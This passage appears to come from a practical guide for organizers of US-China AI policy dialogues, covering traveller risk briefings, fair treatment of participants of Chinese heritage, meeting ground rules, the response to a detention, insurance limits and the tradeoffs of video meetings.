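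It is better not to write the answers down. A list of which delegates have parents in Shanghai would be very useful to an intelligence service, and a hacker could steal it. The organizer only needs to record follow-up tasks, such as "send letter to security office".

The hardest fairness question in these conversations is how to discuss risks that depend on a participant's ancestry. The US State Department says China has disproportionately targeted Americans of Chinese origin for espionage investigations, particularly those with past ties to the US government. If organizers omit this to avoid giving offense, participants will lack information they need. But warning only the delegates with Chinese surnames would be insulting, and leaving them off the trip could be illegal, because US law generally forbids employers from assigning work by ancestry or national origin.

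The University of Michigan's *U-M Framework for Conducting Sensitive Research or Critical Technology Research* gives all travelers the same questions about nationality, second citizenships, past employers, activist relatives and information about them online. Each traveler decides which apply. This is a sensible approach for dialogue organizers too. They can give everyone the full warning, including the part about Chinese heritage, and offer everyone a private call.

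People skim uniform briefings. The sentence that applies to a Chinese-born delegate should come with her invitation, not in a packet sent the week before the meeting, so that she can read it before accepting. If she prefers not to travel, she should be able to speak by video or take part in the next meeting held elsewhere, without being asked why. If she goes, the organizer shouldn't casually make her the interpreter or go-between, since that gives her more private contact with the Chinese side.

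A Chinese guest who studied in California or has a daughter at an American college may face more questions at home than a colleague without such ties. The Chinese co-host is usually better placed than a foreign organizer to raise this, although some guests would rather discuss it with a foreigner than with their own university.

Michigan also asks travelers to decide in advance what level of risk they would refuse and how they would leave if things got worse. For example, someone who has decided in March that she won't go if Washington arrests a prominent Chinese executive will find it easier to cancel if that happens in May. Michigan's risk chart is meant to help travelers think through these decisions, not to predict events.

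### In the room

The chairs should open with a few rules and explain how the rules protect participants. No one should ask for or volunteer unpublished computing figures, government drafts, details of military work or the private views of named officials. Anyone may decline a question without giving a reason.

Group discussions commonly allow participants to pass. *Ground rules for the dialogue*, from the Danish workplace body BFA, includes "It's OK to pass." American universities have gone further for students with ties to China. After Beijing imposed a security law on Hong Kong in 2020, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that students in a Chinese politics class at Princeton would put codes instead of names on their work, and that Harvard Business School might excuse worried students from sensitive discussions. Codes can't conceal the identities of twenty well-known experts in a dialogue,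 but organizers can excuse them from sensitive discussions. Passing is awkward if people do it only when they have something to hide, so both chairs should decline a harmless question or two on the first morning.

Organizers usually use the Chatham House Rule for notes, but it may not hide who said what in a small group whose members' names are public. "A Chinese chip executive told us" could identify one person. UMass Boston's *Dialogue Process* sets a stricter rule, under which participants don't attribute statements to anyone afterwards, even anonymously. Organizers of AI dialogues should probably adopt it.

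Organizers can't promise secrecy. An American with a clearance may have to report a contact, and a Chinese scholar may have to tell her employer what people said. The chairs should say so at the start, so everyone knows this before speaking.

Organizers need separate consent for photographs, because a picture of a Chinese engineer beside a former Pentagon official can circulate without an explanation of why they met. If participants leave their phones outside, they should keep the keys to their own lockers. The NSF SECURE Center also treats separation from a device as something to report.

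Finally, a named person should be available by phone day and night. Northwestern University's *Arrest and Detention Abroad* directs travelers in legal trouble to a consulate and to either their trip leader or a 24-hour university line. A small think tank may have no such line, in which case two staff members will have to take turns answering the phone, with at least one of them outside China.

### Debriefs and publication

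Within a week of the dialogue, the organizer should ask participants whether anything odd happened, such as a request to carry a package, an offer of paid work, or a conversation that kept returning to a colleague's unpublished research. The organizer should then remind them of any reports they owe to a university, funder or security office. This is a safety check, and the organizer shouldn't turn it into a record of what each Chinese guest said.

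Human Rights Watch urged universities in 2019 to track Chinese government pressure on their students and scholars. Dialogue organizers could similarly track incidents and share anonymized reports with each other, since each now knows only about its own meetings.

Publication is riskier for some participants than for others. The Safe AI Forum's dialogue series publishes the names of people who sign its statements, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. A scientist of Yao's standing can judge that risk for himself. A more junior participant may feel unable to refuse, or may agree at the meeting and later find that her employer objects to a sentence in the statement.

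Before publishing a joint statement, the organizer should send participants the final text in English and Chinese, allow at least two weeks for replies, and let people withdraw without explanation. But if nineteen of twenty people sign, readers will notice who didn't. A summary under the two chairs' names avoids this, though it carries less weight. When Chinese participants seem hesitant, the chairs' summary is the better choice.

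### A two-day meeting of twenty people

Suppose an American think tank and a Beijing university plan two days of talks in Beijing on testing AI models, with ten people from each country. The Americans include a retired official with a clearance, an AI company engineer, and a Shanghai-born professor who is now a US citizen.

| When | What the organizers do |
|---|---|
| 12 weeks before | Agree on funders, topics and the kinds of guest; screen names; ask the Chinese university which approvals and police filings it needs; request insurance quotes |
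| 10 weeks before | Send invitations with the full list of partners and the risk warning; begin private calls |
| 8 weeks before | Help guests apply for visas and for permission from employers or security offices |
| 6 weeks before | Collect slides for legal review in each country; ask authors to post what they can |
| 4 weeks before | Drop anything the lawyers haven't cleared; settle the program; write the emergency plan and test every phone number in it |
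| 3 weeks before | Check that the Chinese university has made any police filing, which is due at least 15 days ahead |
| 1 week before | Hold the briefing; recheck lists, export notices and travel advice; decide whether to go ahead |
| During the meeting | Confirm each arrival, evening check-in and departure |
| 1 week after | Debrief participants; remind them of reports they owe; collect travel devices |
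| 4 weeks after | Publish only what participants have approved; delete passport scans and other personal files |

Twelve weeks might be too short if the meeting were in Boston, because some of the Chinese guests could wait months for a visa.

The briefing should fit on one page and contain nothing that would embarrass anyone if a border officer read it. In substance, the Americans' version would say:

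- This is a private meeting and you have no immunity. The hosts, funders and any officials attending are listed overleaf.
- China has detained a few visiting scholars and stopped others from leaving. This is rare, but it can last for years. People of Chinese origin and people who have worked for the US government appear to face more risk. Call the contact below if you want to talk about your own situation.
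- Enter on your US passport with the right visa, and describe the trip truthfully.
- Bring the travel phone and laptop, without unpublished technical files.
- Don't ask for unpublished figures or government drafts, and don't offer any. You may decline any question.
- Note ideas without names. Ask before taking photographs.
- Don't carry packages for anyone or agree to paid work during the trip.
- Text the contact when you clear passport control and at nine each evening. If we hear nothing for two hours, we will start calling.
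- If officers hold you, stay calm, don't lie, and ask them to notify the US embassy (+86 10 8531 4000). Ask for an interpreter before you sign anything. When a consular officer brings a privacy waiver, write our contact's name on it.

Without that waiver, a consular officer can't discuss the case with the organizer or even the participant's family, according to the University of Michigan's *Detention or Arrest While Abroad*.

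Organizers should give the Chinese guests their own page in Chinese, reminding them to stay within what their employers have approved and telling them whom the Americans may contact if one of the guests stops replying.

### The first 48 hours

Suppose the Shanghai-born professor misses her nine o'clock text. At eleven, the contact calls her phone, her hotel and the Chinese co-host. If no one can find her, he calls the embassy that night. The International Science Council describes planned responses like this as "time critical". Speed also matters because China has four days to notify a consulate of a detention, and the embassy may not know about it until the organizer calls.

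He then tells her family and employer, in that order, and starts a dated log. Her employer's security staff should cut off her devices' access to email and shared files, but delete nothing. The organizer also looks for a Chinese lawyer who has handled such cases, though state security may not let the lawyer see her.

By the next morning, the organizer needs to tell the other Americans what has happened. Each should decide whether to leave, and the organizer should pay for any flight changes. The meeting should stop. Holding the second session would put the Chinese participants in a very difficult position, because anyone who expressed sympathy might face consequences. The organizer can ask the co-host what it knows, but shouldn't press individual Chinese colleagues for help or name them in messages.

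On the second day, the family has to decide about publicity. Min Zin's relatives and colleagues didn't know where he was for more than a week. According to Kurlantzick, the *New York Times* then reported his arrest, and China's foreign ministry confirmed it within hours. Six days later, his institute, ISP-Myanmar, demanded his release in its *Statement on the Wrongful Detention of U Min Zin* (2026). The US government later declared the detention wrongful, and President Trump raised it with Xi. Publicity may have forced China to confirm the arrest, but it hasn't freed him. In September, CBS News' *Wife of American scholar wrongfully detained in China* reported that he had spent more than 100 days at what human rights groups call a "black site".

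Staying silent for two days is usually worthwhile, because a family can't take back a statement once it has made one. The family should also set a date to reconsider, perhaps after the first consular visit is due, so that the silence doesn't continue just because nobody decided to end it.

If officers at passport control stop her from leaving but don't detain her, she can do much of this herself. She should ask which authority imposed the ban and request written reasons, then call the embassy, which may not otherwise learn of it. She should keep her hotel room and check when her visa expires, because the ban could make her overstay. The US State Department warns that extensions can take weeks and that overstaying can bring a fine or detention. If she has a choice, she should not sign anything without advice.

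When a Chinese guest comes to Boston, the organizer should be ready to confirm the invitation by phone if border officers question him for hours, and should ask him before calling his employer. If police arrest him, the consular convention requires the American authorities to notify the Chinese consulate even if he objects, so the organizer can't promise to keep the arrest from his government.

A guest who disappears after flying home to China is the hardest case. No foreign consulate can help him, and a public campaign by Americans could support an accusation that he worked for them. The organizer should follow any instructions he or his family gave in advance. If they gave none, it should ask about him discreetly through one trusted person and avoid messaging him repeatedly.

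### Insurance and what an organizer can't promise

The State Department recommends travel insurance and suggests asking whether a policy covers evacuation, medical care and cancellation. None of these coverages pays for a lawyer in an espionage case, and medical evacuation coverage doesn't allow someone under an exit ban to leave the country.

Ordinary travel policies commonly exclude losses caused by government action, by breaking local law, or by dangers the buyer already knew about. An insurer could use any of these exclusions to reject a claim over detention in China, since China will say the traveler broke its law and the US government publishes a warning about detention there. Some kidnap-and-ransom policies do cover detention, and may pay for crisis advisers, legal costs or lost salary. But these policies also often exclude visa violations and genuine crimes, so the insurer has to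 judge whether a charge is genuine even when the evidence is secret.

Before buying kidnap insurance, an organizer should get written answers on whether an accusation of spying counts as an illegal act, whether an exit ban counts as detention if the person is living in a hotel, and whether the policy covers a retired official who is a guest and not an employee. It should also ask what it may tell participants, because insurers often require customers to keep this cover confidential.

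*Managing the Unthinkable*, from the travel assistance company On Call International, describes helping detained travelers with the practicalities of legal proceedings abroad. Such help could be valuable in an emergency, but a company that finds a lawyer doesn't necessarily pay the lawyer's fees. The University of Michigan tells its travelers that it can't get them out of jail, provide legal services or pay fees connected with an arrest. A think tank should be just as clear about what it can't do, and decide beforehand how much it would spend on a lawyer or on flights for relatives.

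The briefing should also tell participants, before they accept, that none of its precautions guarantees a safe return, so that they can still decline. Michigan says there is "no method to completely protect" people whose research is inherently sensitive.

### Should organizers tell governments in advance?

Enrolling in the State Department's traveler program has little downside for American travelers and helps the embassy reach them in an emergency. The organizer can also give the embassy's consular section the dates of the dialogue, the hotel and the names of Americans who agree to share them.

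Briefing the FBI or CIA is riskier because Chinese investigators may see it as spying, as they probably did with Hideji Suzuki's contacts with Japanese intelligence. An organizer can ask the FBI for warnings about a particular institute, which may be useful, but should not agree to ask Chinese guests questions on the FBI's behalf. The organizer also should not give the FBI the guests' names unless the law requires it.

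The Chinese government will often know about the meeting through the co-host, visa applications or a police filing. Trying to hide an otherwise lawful meeting from either government would gain little and look bad later. Organizers should tell participants which agencies they have informed, so that no one has to guess when an official asks.

### Do online meetings reduce the risk?

Meeting by video reduces the risk for both sides, but much less for the Chinese participants. Americans avoid the danger of detention or an exit ban during the meeting. Chinese participants avoid US visa applications and border checks, and perhaps the need for a travel permit. But they are still speaking from China, on a connection they should assume the authorities can monitor, and anyone on the call can record them.

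The video service can also be a security risk. In December 2020, US prosecutors charged Xinjiang Jin, a Zoom employee in China, with helping the Chinese authorities disrupt online commemorations of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. They also accused him of passing on information about users. Jin has not stood trial, but Zoom admitted closing several accounts at Beijing's request.

Export law also applies to video calls, and Stony Brook University requires an export review for closed events, including virtual ones. What an American says on a call from home could also put her at risk if she later visits China. The State Department says China has detained people over private messages they sent from outside the country.

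Video calls work well for planning, for discussing published papers, and for including people who shouldn't travel. They work poorly for frank conversation, because each speaker has to wonder who else is listening.

### How much caution is too much?

*Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that Chinese technology companies declined to meet visiting advisers to the US Congress in July 2026. At the time, Washington was accusing the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models. The companies had good reason to be careful, but the advisers left without hearing from the people who build the systems they had come to ask about.

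Safety advice can also keep participants from saying useful things if they follow it literally. The State Department tells travelers to avoid expressing, even privately, opinions that might embarrass the Chinese authorities. That is reasonable for a tourist, but an AI expert who follows it can't tell her Chinese counterparts that their rules for testing models are too weak, which may be the most useful thing she has to say. She can instead base the criticism on published documents, avoid mocking anyone, and raise it in a session whose topic both hosts have approved.

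Strict rules on a few subjects, such as unpublished technical details and government drafts, are justified despite their drawbacks. Other rules mostly give the appearance of caution. For example, banning phones from the room does little good if twenty people go home with detailed notes, and the ban may oblige some of them to file a report. If the lawyers' advice reduces a session to prepared statements, the organizer should cancel it and circulate the papers, so that no one takes even a small risk of detention to hear a text they could read at home.
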